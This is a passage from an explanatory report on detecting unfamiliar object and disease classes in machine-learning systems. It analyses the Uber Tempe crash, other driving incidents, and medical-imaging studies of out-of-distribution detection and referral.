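The system first detected objects using radar, cameras and lidar, which sends out laser light and calculates distance from the time the reflection takes to return. The reflection gives an object's position but doesn't identify it. The system then tracked each object from one reading to the next, calculated its speed and heading, and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown.

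The label mattered most in the next step, prediction. The software assigned the object a goal typical of its class, then used that goal and the object's earlier positions (its tracking history) to generate several possible paths. If one of these crossed the SUV's path, the system adjusted speed or steering, and in an emergency it could brake hard.

| Label | Assumed goal | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
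| Vehicle in a traffic lane | Follow the lane | Along the lane, adjusted for earlier positions |
| Bicycle in a traffic lane | Follow the lane | Along the lane, adjusted for earlier positions |
| Pedestrian away from a crossing | None | Based on observed movement, if the label stays the same |
| Other | None | Stays where it is |

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. Suppose an object is 3 metres from the kerb and, 1.7 seconds later, 6 metres from it. From these two positions, the software can calculate that the object is moving away from the kerb at about 1.8 metres per second. If the label then changes, the software has only the second position and can't calculate a speed, so it has to rely on the goal associated with the new label or assume the object is standing still.

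A wrong label could therefore make the prediction wrong even if the sensors had located the object correctly. The software assigned the object the wrong goal, and if the label kept changing, it also lost the evidence of how the object was moving.

### The labels in the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, the SUV was driving itself along the right-hand lane of a road with a 45 mph limit. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was crossing the road from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no pedestrian crossing. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the SUV hit and killed her. Its records show these labels and predictions:

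| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, and not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
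| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

At 4.2 seconds, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle", so the software discarded her earlier positions and predicted that she would stay put. By 3.9 seconds, the label had lasted long enough for a new history to form. But vehicles usually follow their lane, so the software now predicted that she would travel along the left lane, parallel to the SUV. The same two predictions followed when the label became "bicycle", and neither had her walking across the road.

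The label "other" at 1.5 seconds was especially harmful because it led the software to treat her as a stationary object partly in the SUV's lane and plan to steer to the right of her. But she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds she was fully in the SUV's path and the plan no longer worked.

Her movement could be predicted without a label. The radar first detected her about 3 metres from the kerb of the central reservation. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she had just entered the left lane, which began about 6 metres from that kerb according to NTSB's road measurements. If she continued in a straight line at the same speed, she would walk another 7 metres before impact and end up 13 metres from the kerb. That would put her in front of the SUV, whose lane lay between about 10 and 14 metres from the kerb. The SUV was still 74 metres away when she entered the left lane.

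The developers had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. A rough calculation with these limits gives a stopping distance of 42 metres. The SUV was about 50 metres away when the label first became "bicycle", so a correct prediction even then would have left enough room to stop. When the software recognised an emergency, at 1.2 seconds, the SUV was about 22 metres away.

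### Why the brakes and the operator didn't help

Even after the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently for no reason. Real emergencies are rare, so even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false, as with the archive's buses.

After that second, the system could no longer prevent a crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

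By the time the software detected the emergency, most of the opportunity to avoid it had passed. Braking immediately would have slowed the SUV only to about 35 mph, because the limits in force made the braking build up slowly. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have slowed the SUV to about 23 mph with the same maximum braking.

The other safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and react. But its investigators also cited research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation and get worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. This seriously weakens any plan to have a person watch for unfamiliar objects, since a good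 system might go weeks without needing intervention.

### A known class with the wrong label

The Tempe crash shows that wrong and changing labels can cause harm when other parts of a system depend on them. It wasn't strictly a case of concept evolution, because "pedestrian" was one of the system's known classes. It also wasn't simply a case of a closed-set classifier forcing a known label onto everything, because the system could answer "other" and sometimes did.

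The software also had no rule for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could label someone there a pedestrian, but it wouldn't assume that the person intended to cross. It might still have predicted the woman's path from her movement if it had labelled her a pedestrian continuously. Adding a class to the classifier wouldn't have fixed this, because the missing rule concerned a class the software already had. The gap was foreseeable, since Uber's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times and their operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block.

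It is less clear why the system never labelled her a pedestrian. One passage in the NTSB report attributes this to the absence of a crossing. Elsewhere, the report says that a crossing affected only the goal the system assumed for a pedestrian, and that the wrong labels resulted from the general difficulty of identifying objects. A person pushing a bicycle has some features of two known classes, which might explain why the label kept changing, but the NTSB didn't establish this.

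The sensors seem to have captured enough information. When NTSB asked what difference Uber's later changes would have made, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said this version correctly labelled the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the SUV's path, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was Uber's own test, on a case its engineers already knew, so it doesn't show how the new software would handle other unusual pedestrians.

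The detectors in earlier sections would make the road safer only if the vehicle's planner responded sensibly to unknown objects. Suppose this vehicle used the archive's best unfamiliarity score, which correctly flagged a new kind of electric scooter as unknown. The software would still label the scooter "other" and predict that it would stay where it was.

### What Uber changed

Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. The new version based its predictions on all of the object's earlier positions and on the goals associated with its current label. If the label went from "vehicle" to "bicycle", the software could still use the fact that the object had been moving sideways for two seconds. Uber also added mid-block crossing to a pedestrian's possible goals.

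The company removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported that these changes did not increase false alarms. But it resumed public-road testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, where the vehicle had more time to check each object and met fewer kinds of traffic. The result might have been different at 45 mph across a city.

Uber also stopped disabling Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, which it had done partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these figures are probably optimistic. In a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, the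 same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Volvo's system also had to recognise pedestrians, but it worked separately from Uber's, so it might not make the same mistake at the same moment. This advantage depends on how different the two systems are. If both learned from similar pictures, they could both fail on the same new class.

### Two crashes that researchers cite

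Researchers who study concept evolution sometimes cite two other incidents to explain why new classes are dangerous. In 2016, a Google car hit a bus and a Tesla crashed into a truck. The official accounts don't support the first example and only partly support the second.

The Google car was preparing to turn right in Mountain View, California, when sandbags blocked its way. It stopped, let some vehicles pass, and then moved back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph as a bus was passing at 15 mph. According to Google's accident report, as described by CBS News, the car's left front made contact with the bus's right side. No one was injured.

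The car had detected the bus. According to *Scenes from the streets* (2016), from Google's self-driving car project (now Waymo), the software predicted that the bus would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, expected the same. The developers then changed the software to account for buses and other large vehicles being less likely to yield than smaller ones. This fix depended on recognising the class and knowing how its members behave, so the error was in predicting the behaviour of a familiar kind of object.

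The Tesla crash happened near Williston, Florida. The car was using Autopilot, a driver assistance system that controls speed and steering but requires the driver's full attention. When a tractor-trailer crossed the car's path, neither the car nor its driver braked, and the driver died.

*ODI Resume* (2017), a report by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the Tesla's emergency braking required its camera and radar to agree. The camera system had learned to recognise vehicles from a large collection of pictures of their rear ends, and the side of a trailer was not one of its targets. The radar was designed for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, but the trailer was moving across the road.

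Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose each sensor wrongly reports a hazard in 1% of harmless situations and misses 10% of real hazards. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm in only 0.01% of harmless situations, but at least one misses the hazard in 19% of dangerous ones. A miss was more likely with the crossing trailer than this calculation suggests, because neither sensor was designed to detect it.

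Whether the trailer belonged to a new class depends on how we describe the classes. Its side was an unfamiliar view of a known class if the camera's class was "vehicle", but fell outside the class if that was "rear of a vehicle". In either case, the system missed the truck altogether, whereas a closed-set classifier shown a bus gives it one of the labels it was trained on. NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

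Adding side views of trucks to the training data wouldn't have been enough. NHTSA asked a dozen car manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none had designed it to respond to crossing vehicles in models up to 2016. In track tests, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to an artificial vehicle crossing or turning across its path. NHTSA found no defect and noted that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to give way, together with the car driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

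| Incident | What the system did | Was it a new class? |
|---|---|---|
| Google car and bus, 2016 | Detected the bus but expected it to yield | No |
| Tesla and trailer, 2016 | Did not detect the trailer as a hazard | Arguably, for the camera, but the crash was also outside the system's design |
| Uber and pedestrian, 2018 | Detected her but gave her changing labels and wrong paths | No |

Another incident may be closer to what researchers have in mind. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test vehicles hit a bent bollard that was leaning from a bicycle lane into the vehicle's lane. A system could easily fail to recognise such an unusual shape. But the NTSB described the incident only briefly and didn't report how the software labelled the bollard, so the cause could equally have been a late detection or a badly planned path.

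These crashes are also old, so while they show how a driving system can fail to detect an object or go wrong after detecting it, they don't show how often today's vehicles do so. Nor do they show that new classes are harmless on the road. They do show that an unfamiliar object is one of several possible causes, and that an investigator needs the system's internal records to distinguish them. The Uber and Tesla crashes, for example, look alike from outside because in both cases the car failed to brake for something in front of it.

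### Avoiding an object without naming it

A car can avoid an object without identifying it. Lidar can locate a fallen ladder just as well as a known type of vehicle, as long as enough light comes back. The software can record the object's location in an occupancy grid, which divides the area around the car into small cells and marks which are occupied. The planner then searches for a path through the empty cells. If the occupied cells shift from one reading to the next, the software can estimate the object's speed without assigning it a class.

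The earlier calculation for Tempe works this way, using two positions and the time between them. A planner that relied on those measurements would have predicted that the woman would enter the SUV's lane, whether the system labeled her "vehicle", "bicycle" or "other".

Some predictions still need a class. A child standing at the kerb and a post of the same height both occupy a few cells and have zero speed, but only the child may step into the road. The Google car had the bus's position, but predicting whether the bus would yield also depended on its class, because buses are less likely to yield. Position and speed are most useful for predicting the next second or so, while the class helps predict changes in movement that haven't begun.

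A class-free system also has to decide which occupied cells matter. A plastic bag and a concrete block can fill the same number of cells, and braking hard for every bag could cause rear-end crashes. Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these to false alarms.

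Uber's system already had a label for unknown objects, so the important choice was what the planner should assume about them. Before the crash, the planner assumed that they wouldn't move. The changed system also used their earlier positions. A more cautious planner could assume that an unknown object might start moving in any direction. An object that can reach 2 metres per second could be anywhere within 4 metres of its starting point after two seconds, and 4 metres is about the width of a lane on the road in Tempe. The car would have to slow down for almost every unknown object beside its lane, including bags on the verge.

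Open-vocabulary detectors instead match objects to a list of names, as the vision-language models in earlier sections do. Adding "person pushing a bicycle" to such a list might have produced a better label in Tempe, but that label might have been no more useful than "other" unless the prediction software also had a rule for how such a person moves.

Methods that look for a group of outliers can wrongly report a new class when a car reads the same object repeatedly. If a car scans an unfamiliar object ten times per second, it collects 56 readings in 5.6 seconds. These readings would lie close together in feature space and exceed ECSMiner's minimum group size of 50. The system needs to count separate objects, preferably seen by different cars in different places, before a developer treats the readings as a new class.

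### Finding unfamiliar scenes after the drive

Developers can search recordings sent back by a fleet of cars for classes their networks haven't learned, without the time pressure of driving. A method that takes an hour to find a new kind of scooter is far too slow to help a car avoid it, but it can still help the fleet recognise that kind of scooter later.

*Novelty Detection and Learning from Extremely Weak Supervision* (2019) describes an experiment with a class that was missing from training. The researchers used iRoads, a collection of road pictures sorted by driving conditions. They trained a network of the same type as VGG16 on 80% of the collection but left out every picture labelled "rainy day". The network labelled those pictures "night" with almost 90% confidence.

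They also tested their own classifier, xClass, which compares pictures with stored examples called prototypes. When the rainy pictures arrived, its confidence fell, and it responded by creating a new class. Because each class consists of prototypes and a rule for matching them, xClass could add the class without retraining a deep network.

The class missing from training was a kind of weather, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar objects on the road. It also shows that whether a change counts as concept drift or a new class depends on the network's labels. Rain is concept drift for a network that classifies objects, but a new class for one that classifies driving conditions.

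A more recent method searches for unusual scenes using language embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *Towards Explainable, Safe Autonomous Driving with Language Embeddings for Novelty Identification* (2024) tested whether the method could find a single unusual scene in a larger collection. The algorithm returned a "novel set" containing this scene and any ordinary scenes it had wrongly selected, so a smaller set left less for a person to check.

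On TUMTraf, one of the two driving datasets in the tests, every set contained only the unusual scene. On LAVA, the other dataset, the sets contained between 1 and 88 scenes and averaged 14, or about 3% of the available pictures. Someone would therefore have to look through 14 pictures on average to find the right one, which is slow for a fleet that records millions of pictures but much faster than checking them all.

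The method was much better at noticing that something was present than that it was missing:

| Feature of the scene | Set size when only one scene had it | Set size when only one scene lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign | 3 | 35 |
| Pedestrian | 3 | 88 |
| Construction | 2 | 17 |

This is encouraging for new classes, since a new object adds something to the scene. However, traffic signs, pedestrians and construction are familiar things with common names. They were unusual only within the researchers' collections, so the test doesn't show how well the method would find an object that its language model had never learned to describe.

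Some otherwise ordinary scenes in the novel sets were unusual because rain, fog, glare or motion blur had obscured the camera's view. The researchers counted these as unexpected successes, and developers would probably want to know about them. But the remedy is a clean lens or better pictures in bad weather, not a new class.

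## Unseen diseases in medical imaging

A clinic can often wait hours or days before it acts on an image, and it can ask a specialist, whereas a car has only seconds to deal with an unfamiliar object. Clinics also encounter unseen classes far more often than cars do, because most diseases are rare and a network needs many labelled images of each disease it is meant to recognise.

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, studied skin photographs in which 26 common conditions accounted for about 80% of the cases. Hundreds of rarer conditions made up the rest, some with only one case. If a classifier were trained on only the 26 common conditions, about one patient in five would therefore have a disease it could not recognize. Most diseases that are new to a classifier are already known to doctors, but occasionally one is new to everybody,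 as COVID-19 was in 2019.

### A new disease or a new scanner

An unfamiliarity score can rise for reasons unrelated to disease. A blurred photograph, a different scanner or a hospital that stains its tissue samples differently can produce unusual activations. Only an unseen disease needs a doctor's opinion. For the other causes, staff should retake the blurred photograph or test the network on images from the new scanner or hospital.

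*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 unfamiliarity scores on three networks and separated these causes. One network classifies cells on tissue slides as dividing, merely resembling dividing cells, or neither. Another names the instrument in video frames of gallbladder surgery. The third distinguishes brain MRI scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease.

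Each network received images of its known classes under changed conditions, such as a different scanner or surgical smoke. It also received "near" images with new content, such as other tumour types, other instruments, or brains with strokes. The table gives the AUROC for changed conditions, then for near images.

| Score | Cells | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 0.992 / 0.918 | 0.651 / 0.971 | 1.000 / 0.995 |
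| ViM | 0.597 / 0.627 | 0.724 / 0.811 | 0.988 / 0.984 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.580 / 0.616 | 0.341 / 0.554 | 0.988 / 0.977 |
| Highest softmax share | 0.534 / 0.559 | 0.320 / 0.502 | 0.370 / 0.535 |
| Energy | 0.545 / 0.569 | 0.320 / 0.402 | 0.339 / 0.494 |

MDSEns computes the Mahalanobis score at many layers and takes a weighted sum. ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how much of an image's activations lies in directions along which the training images' activations hardly vary.

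The first three scores look excellent on brain scans, but they react as strongly to a different scanner or MRI setting as to new content. A hospital couldn't tell from an alarm based on any of them whether a patient had had a stroke or the scan had come from a new machine. The stroke and tumour scans also came from other datasets, so the detectors may have been responding partly to differences in how those scans were made.

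In the cell images, MDSEns almost perfectly separated the training images from a new tumour type that came from a different species, scanner and institution. It did much less well with another new tumour type, which came from the same scanner and institution as the training images. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of MDSEns's success comes from changes in imaging, which show up in the early layers that respond to edges and colours.

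MDSEns also had an advantage in these tests that it wouldn't have in a hospital. It weights its layers using sample images from outside the training data, and here those samples came from the same collections as the near test images. The cell test also isn't strictly a test of new classes, because dividing cells belong to the same class even when they come from a new kind of tumour.

Scores based on logits did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. When the surgery network labelled an instrument "grasper", its softmax probability averaged 79% for instruments from the kind of video it was trained on, and 94% for robotic instruments from operations on pigs. But on ImageNet, scores based on logits tend to do better than those based on features, so a hospital can't rely on tests with everyday photographs to choose a method.

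### Rare conditions as stand-ins

Roy and colleagues avoided most of the scanner problem by taking known and unseen conditions from the same source. Medical assistants at 17 sites in California and Hawaii photographed 14,427 cases with ordinary digital cameras, and dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. The researchers treated conditions with at least 100 cases as known. They divided the other 199, which were rare, so that none appeared in more than one column of this table.

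| | Training | Tuning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common conditions | 26 (8,854 cases) | 26 (1,251 cases) | 26 (1,192 cases) |
| Rare conditions | 68 (1,111 cases) | 66 (1,082 cases) | 65 (937 cases) |

The 68 rare training conditions stand in for diseases the network will meet later, as in outlier exposure. Unlike in outlier exposure, each condition gets its own output, even if it has only one or two cases. The unfamiliarity score is the sum of the softmax probabilities of these 68 outputs.

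Suppose the network gives an unseen rash a 30% probability of being eczema, 15% for all the other common conditions together, and an average of 0.8% for each of the 68 rare ones. Eczema has the largest single share, but the rare conditions add up to 55%, so the unfamiliarity score is 0.55, regardless of which rare condition the rash resembles most.

Training uses a loss with two parts:

loss = −log(share of the true condition) − λ × log(total share of its group)

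The groups are "common" and "rare". If the network assigns a rare training case a probability of 10% for its own condition and 60% for the rare group as a whole, the first part of the loss is 2.30 and the second is 0.51λ. The second part trains the network to place rare cases among the rare conditions, which is the most it can do with a disease that was not in its training data.

| Method | AUROC | Accuracy on common conditions |
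|---|---|---|
| Softmax share, no stand-ins | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| Mahalanobis score, no stand-ins | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 0.729 | 68.2% |
| One "other" class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes, λ = 0 | 0.783 | 75.6% |
| 68 rare classes, λ = 0.1 | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| 68 rare classes, λ = 1 | 0.713 | 50.5% |
| Five networks combined | 0.830 | 76.3% |

Most of the gain over using a single "other" class came from splitting that class into several. The group term improved results slightly at λ = 0.1 but made them much worse at λ = 1, probably because the network then learned mainly to separate common diseases from rare ones.

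The Mahalanobis score did worse than the softmax share here, although distance-based scores did best in *OpenMIBOOD*. Roy and colleagues attribute this to some conditions having few examples, which makes the averages and variances unreliable. Another possible reason is that their common and rare cases came from the same clinics, so a distance score had no change of scanner to detect.

The AUROC rose with the number of rare training conditions used as stand-ins, from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.774 with 34 and 0.794 with 68. It was still rising at 68, so a larger collection of rare cases might do better, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more conditions from that of more images.

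The combined networks were best at detecting high-risk diseases, which can cause death or permanent harm if untreated. The AUROC was 0.892 for these, compared with 0.814 for medium-risk and 0.833 for low-risk diseases, but only 64 test cases were high-risk. The AUROC for the darkest skin types was higher, at 0.943, but it comes from 28 known and 18 unseen cases.

All these results apply to clinics like those that supplied the training cases. At other clinics, different cameras and patients could raise the scores of common conditions too. But Roy and colleagues point out that a real clinic would also see some of the rare conditions used in training, which should be easier to catch.

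### What each kind of error costs

AUROC weights both kinds of error equally, so Roy and colleagues also assigned each outcome a penalty. A wrong diagnosis has a penalty of 1, whether the condition is common or unseen. Abstaining on a common condition has a penalty of 0.5, because the patient can still get advice elsewhere. Correct diagnoses and abstentions on unseen conditions have no penalty.

These costs imply a rule for when to abstain. Let q be the probability that a patient has one of the 26 common conditions, and suppose the network diagnoses those correctly 76.3% of the time. Then

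expected cost of answering = 1 − 0.763q

expected cost of abstaining = 0.5q

The two are equal when q is about 0.79, so the network should abstain if the chance of an unseen condition is above 21%. If the penalty for giving an unseen condition a common label were 10 instead of 1, because some of these conditions are dangerous, the threshold would fall to about 2.6%. The published penalty for labelling a life-threatening disease as eczema is the same as for mislabelling a harmless one.

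On the test set, the combined networks had the lowest cost at a threshold that caught 92% of unseen conditions. But 44% of the test cases had unseen conditions, compared with 22% in the full collection. With the test mix, always abstaining would have an average cost of 0.28, and never abstaining 0.57. With the full collection's mix, the averages would be 0.39 and 0.40. Abstaining therefore reduces the cost more on the test set than it would with the clinics' real patients, and the best threshold for those patients would probably catch fewer than 92% of unseen conditions.

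### The ISIC 2019 challenge

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs public competitions in skin-lesion diagnosis, and its 2019 competition tested systems on a class absent from the training data. Entrants trained their systems on 25,331 dermoscopic images, close-ups taken with a magnifying instrument, in eight categories. The test set had 8,238 images, and *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* reports that 2,047 of them, about a quarter, belonged to none of the eight categories.

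Entrants knew that the class was coming but had no official examples of it. *Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data* (2019) describes an entry that used images from outside the challenge to represent it. *Skin cancer detection based on deep learning and entropy* (2019) relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a network spreads its probability:

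entropy = −Σ p_c log p_c

With eight classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has 100% of the probability, to 2.08, when each has 12.5%. If one class has 90% and the others share the rest equally, it is 0.52. When the network confidently labels a lesion from an unseen class, the entropy is therefore low and the lesion is treated as known.

Many images from untrained categories got a confident-looking answer, often a malignant label. In an evaluation led by Combalia (2022), *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, the top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of these images as malignant. Such systems would cause many unnecessary biopsies, according to the evaluation. Since a malignant label is a known label, the missed-new rate must have been at least 47.1%. It was probably higher, because unseen lesions can also get benign labels, which would be the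 more dangerous mistake for an unseen cancer.

Overall accuracy was also much lower than in the 2018 challenge, where the winner's balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) was 88.5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) attributes the fall to two additional classes, squamous cell carcinoma and the unseen one. The unseen class can explain only part of the fall, because a system with 88.5% recall on eight classes and zero on the ninth would still average 78.7%.

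Later studies sometimes exclude the unknown images. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* removes all of them and tests its system on the remaining 6,191 images. That is reasonable for a system designed for eight categories, but a high score on "the ISIC 2019 test set" may not measure how well a system handles unseen diseases.

### COVID-19 as a new class

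A chest X-ray network trained in 2019 had no output for COVID-19. If it had one for pneumonia, that was probably its most common answer for COVID-19 patients whose lungs were badly affected, because the disease often causes pneumonia. The label would have been correct, but a hospital could not have known from it to isolate the patient. The first sign of a new disease might have been an unusual number of pneumonia cases rather than any single unusual X-ray.

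Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*. They gave medical vision-language models the classes "normal" and "pneumonia", then added X-rays of COVID-19 pneumonia, using 300 images from the known classes and 300 from the new one. They also tried ImageNet photographs and CT scans of the two known classes. The table gives the AUROC for UniMedCLIP, the model they used for chest images.

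| Method | COVID-19 | CT scans of known classes | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity to a class name | 0.440 | 0.625 | 0.472 |
| MCM | 0.537 | 0.759 | 0.629 |
| MCM with detailed descriptions | 0.711 | 0.825 | 0.351 |
| LoCoOp with detailed descriptions | 0.779 | 0.829 | 0.442 |

MCM applies a softmax to the similarities between an image and the class names and uses the largest value as its score. With class names alone, it detected COVID-19 barely better than chance. Ju and colleagues replaced the names with descriptions of a disease's diagnosis, location and appearance, which improved detection considerably. LoCoOp also fine-tunes the model on a few images of the known classes, 50 in these tests.

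The methods that were better at detecting COVID-19 were worse at detecting everyday photographs. An AUROC of 0.351 means that the model usually scored an ImageNet photograph as more typical of its two chest classes than a chest X-ray. Ju and colleagues noticed that some medical models put nearly all natural images into a single class with high confidence. A hospital would need a separate check that the input is an X-ray.

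COVID-19 was missing from the list of names in this test, but UniMedCLIP dates from 2024, so the captions it learned from may well have mentioned the disease. A model from 2019 could not have learned from such captions, so the test probably makes the task look easier than it was at the start of the pandemic.

An unseen disease is also harder to detect when the same X-ray shows a condition the network knows. For example, a patient with COVID-19 may also have an enlarged heart. A network that wasn't trained on COVID-19 can recognise the enlarged heart with high confidence, and the COVID-19 then goes unnoticed.

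### Models that may know the disease already

General medical models have learned from far more diseases than any classifier with a fixed list, so they might recognise a condition missing from that list. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a competition based on this idea, in which systems had to recognise six chest X-ray findings, including scoliosis, goitre and infarction, for which entrants received no training labels. The organisers collected 505 test images from the same source as the training labels and 79 from another. At least two radiologists had confirmed each of the 79.

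*CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) argues that this resembles real use, where models encounter abnormalities that nobody labelled in training. But the task differs from detecting a new class, because the organisers know the six names in advance. All 505 images also show at least one of the six findings, so the set can't show how often a detector raises a false alarm for a patient with none of them.

Current results are poor when a model has to detect on its own that the correct diagnosis is missing. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used written case descriptions instead of images. In 18 of 70 cases, the correct diagnosis wasn't among the options, and the researchers added "None of the above" to see which models would choose it.

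| Model | Chose "none" when the diagnosis was missing | Chose "none" when it was listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 of 18 | 0 of 52 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 52 |
| Laya | 9 of 18 | 32 of 52 |

GPT-6 Luna never rejected a correct list, but it accepted 14 of the 18 incorrect ones. Laya caught more of the missing diagnoses only because it chose "none" so often. With only 18 cases, GPT-6 Luna's true rate of rejecting incorrect lists could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%.

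*How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) reports a test of MedGemma-4B, a medical vision-language model, on 200 skin images in which the researchers had covered the main lesion. The model should have declined to diagnose them, but it gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma. When the researchers prompted it to describe the image before deciding, it abstained in 72% of cases. The test shows that changing the prompt can greatly affect whether a model abstains, but it doesn't measure detection of new classes, because the lesions weren't unseen diseases.

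A fluent explanation is not evidence that a model has recognized an abnormality. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, asked five models about pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on 864 chest X-rays, half of which showed one. Two models answered "no" every time, and their explanations listed the signs of a collapsed lung and said they were absent. Yet a linear classifier could detect the condition from the same models' activations. Since these models missed every case of a common condition that the question named, a hospital can't assume that a model will identify a rare disease without being asked about it.

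*SkinGPT-X* (2026) presents a dermatology system and a collection of 564 cases of eight rare skin diseases. Based on these cases, it reports that MedGemma and another general medical model have very limited knowledge of the diseases. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, so it needs independent confirmation.

Other researchers are still improving detectors for fixed lists of diseases. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) address unknown diseases that resemble known ones, which caused the most trouble for the photo archive. Their method examines an image at several scales and trains on artificial examples that are hard to tell from known diseases. They report better detection than earlier methods on three public datasets.

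### After the alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to abstain. The system shows no diagnosis and sends the case to a clinician, who then isn't influenced by a confident wrong label. The alarm threshold determines how much work this creates.

Roy and colleagues' combined networks provide a rough estimate. At a threshold that puts 95% of one group on the correct side, 61.4% of the other group falls on the wrong side. If the scores of common and unseen conditions are spread in similar ways, this holds in both directions. For 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have an unseen condition, the clinic could choose between these settings:

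| Setting | Unseen conditions referred | Common conditions referred | Total referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 95% of unseen conditions | 190 of 200 | 491 of 800 | 681 |
| Refer only 5% of common conditions | 77 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 117 |

With the first setting, dermatologists see more than two-thirds of the patients, so the system saves them little work. With the second, they see far fewer, but the system labels 123 patients with an unseen condition as having a common one. If each referral takes three minutes, referrals take about 34 hours of a specialist's time with the first setting and 6 with the second.

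At least a large share of the alarms is correct in both settings, because unseen conditions are collectively common. But a single new disease that affects one patient in a thousand would still go unrecognized among the other referrals unless someone noticed that several cases looked alike.

The effect also depends on who reads the images now. If a doctor already reads every image, an alarm adds no extra reading and only warns the doctor not to rely on the system's suggestion. But when the system works alone, someone has to read each image it flags, and a clinic that has automated its routine cases may have fewer specialists left to do this.

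Ju and colleagues suggest routing each alarm according to its cause. For example, an image of a known disease from an unfamiliar type of scan could go to a model trained for that scan. In their tests on eye images, however, the scores of everyday photographs overlapped heavily with those of unseen diseases and unfamiliar devices. The system would therefore need another way to sort the alarms, such as reading the scanner's name from the image file.

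Referred cases can become training data, but only slowly. A skin diagnosis may need a biopsy, so the label can take days or weeks to arrive. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand and the developers want 100 cases, Roy and colleagues' minimum for a known condition, they need about 100,000 patients. Hospitals can pool their cases, but the network may then learn to recognise the hospital that sent most of the new images instead of the disease. For many rare conditions, a good referral system may remain the best option.

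### Adding a disease to an approved device

Even if the developers collect enough cases and can add the class without losing accuracy on the old ones, they may still need permission to release the updated network when it is part of an approved medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers plan some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. If the agency authorises the plan as part of the original marketing application, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The FDA issued its guidance in December 2024, and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control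 Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025.

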